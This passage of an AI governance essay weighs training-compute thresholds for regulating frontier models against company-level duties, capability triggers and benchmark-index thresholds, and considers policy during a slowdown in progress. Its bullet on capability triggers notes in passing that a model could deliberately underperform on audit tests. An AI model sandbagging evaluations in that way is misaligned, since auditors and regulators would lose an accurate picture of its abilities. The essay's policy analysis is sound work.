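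Training compute was an attractive choice for a threshold. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that compute is fairly easy to define and measure, and that it closely tracks capability for a given type of model. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when pretraining drove progress, regulators could also roughly estimate a model's capability from the size of the planned training run.

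The two figures reflect different degrees of caution. In early 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* placed 10^25 operations at the frontier, where models might already be dangerous, and 10^26 above it, where new abilities would be hard to predict. The EU chose the lower figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the higher one, and California, New York and Illinois later adopted it too. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) calls both numbers arbitrary but accepts that training compute is one of the most reliable indicators available.

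Forecasters expected these thresholds to cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two public models above 10^26 in April 2025 and projected about 81 by the end of 2028, with 165 above 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less compute than that, so raising the threshold would remove those models from the EU's automatic presumption of systemic risk.

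Anthropic is probably still covered by the state laws, because a single model above the 10^26 threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and its largest models may well exceed that. Duties that apply to each frontier model could still miss its smaller models, however capable they are. A developer that kept every model below the threshold would have no duty under the Illinois law to hire an auditor.

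As training methods improve, a compute threshold becomes more likely to miss capabilities that once justified regulation. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. International agreements that rely on finding large computing clusters face the same difficulty, as the LessWrong user backslashN pointed out after Anthropic's disclosure.

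Training compute has also become harder to count. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Qian, estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will use 55% in late 2026. The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) therefore counts reinforcement learning and other later training. A company might still use a large model to train a smaller one by distillation and report only the smaller one's compute. *Hardware-Level Governance* found no regulator with an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

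Legislators have at least three alternatives:

- **Company-level duties.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models. A company could then be covered however efficiently it trained. But PolicyRisk's summary of the FRONTIER Act shows how a company could avoid such a rule. To count as large, a developer must have both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that spent billions of its investors' money and sold nothing would escape, even if it had the best model in the world. Requiring either high spending or high revenue would close that gap.
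- **Capability triggers.** The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal testing office to define frontier models by the abilities that make them risky, and to update the definition. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have "demonstrated the ability" to speed up AI research substantially. A company could avoid discovering such an ability by not testing for it, or by testing badly. An auditor who ran the tests would make this harder, but a model could still deliberately underperform.
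- **Index scores.** A law could cover every model within, say, 14 points of the best score on the Epoch index, which is about a year of progress. This threshold would move with the frontier. A developer near the line could submit its model with too little time to reason, or improve skills that the index doesn't measure. A secret model could also raise the true frontier without moving the threshold.

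The company-level rule looks best for deciding who must admit an auditor, because revenue and spending are easier to check than capability and a company can't shrink them by finding a better algorithm. Capability tests can then determine how closely the auditor should look. Training compute is still useful as an early warning, which is how *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* uses it.

### If progress had slowed

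Even a slowdown in frontier progress confirmed by auditors could endanger safety policy. Leicht warned in 2024 that during a plateau, politicians lose interest because nothing alarming happens, while companies press them to remove rules in the hope of restarting progress. People who predicted rapidly growing risks appear to have raised a false alarm, so their next warning carries less weight. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and wider adoption create the conditions for a sudden advance.

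The years after ChatGPT's release show how fast AI can grow when the resources it needs already exist. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and most office work was already done on computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. This supports Leicht's point about unused resources, although these had built up in other industries, not during a plateau in AI.

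The opposite view is that a plateau gives governments time to wait for better evidence. Ball's argument for waiting was about a period of rapid progress, but it is stronger when progress is slow. Our understanding of AI and the tools for testing it will improve, so rules written later should be better. If capability is hardly rising, each year of waiting also adds less risk. A government that imposed strict limits during a long plateau could burden a useful industry to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

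Which view is right depends partly on why progress slowed. Waiting would be fairly safe if diminishing returns had persisted despite more compute and new methods, but a slowdown caused by a chip shortage or a voluntary pause could end suddenly. Only someone with access to the companies' records could tell these cases apart. A proven slowdown would weaken the case for capping AI development much more than the case for audits, since without audits nobody would know when the slowdown had ended.

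People have also wrongly concluded before that AI progress had plateaued. A legislature that relaxed its rules because of the "scaling wall" reports of 2024 and 2025 would have done so just before progress accelerated in 2026.

Leicht proposed giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the technology, and relying less on predictions. During a plateau, a government could do this by keeping a modest audit requirement and training its staff, while holding off on stricter limits until evidence justified them. The main difficulty would be political, because the budget for inspectors is easiest to cut when they have nothing alarming to report.
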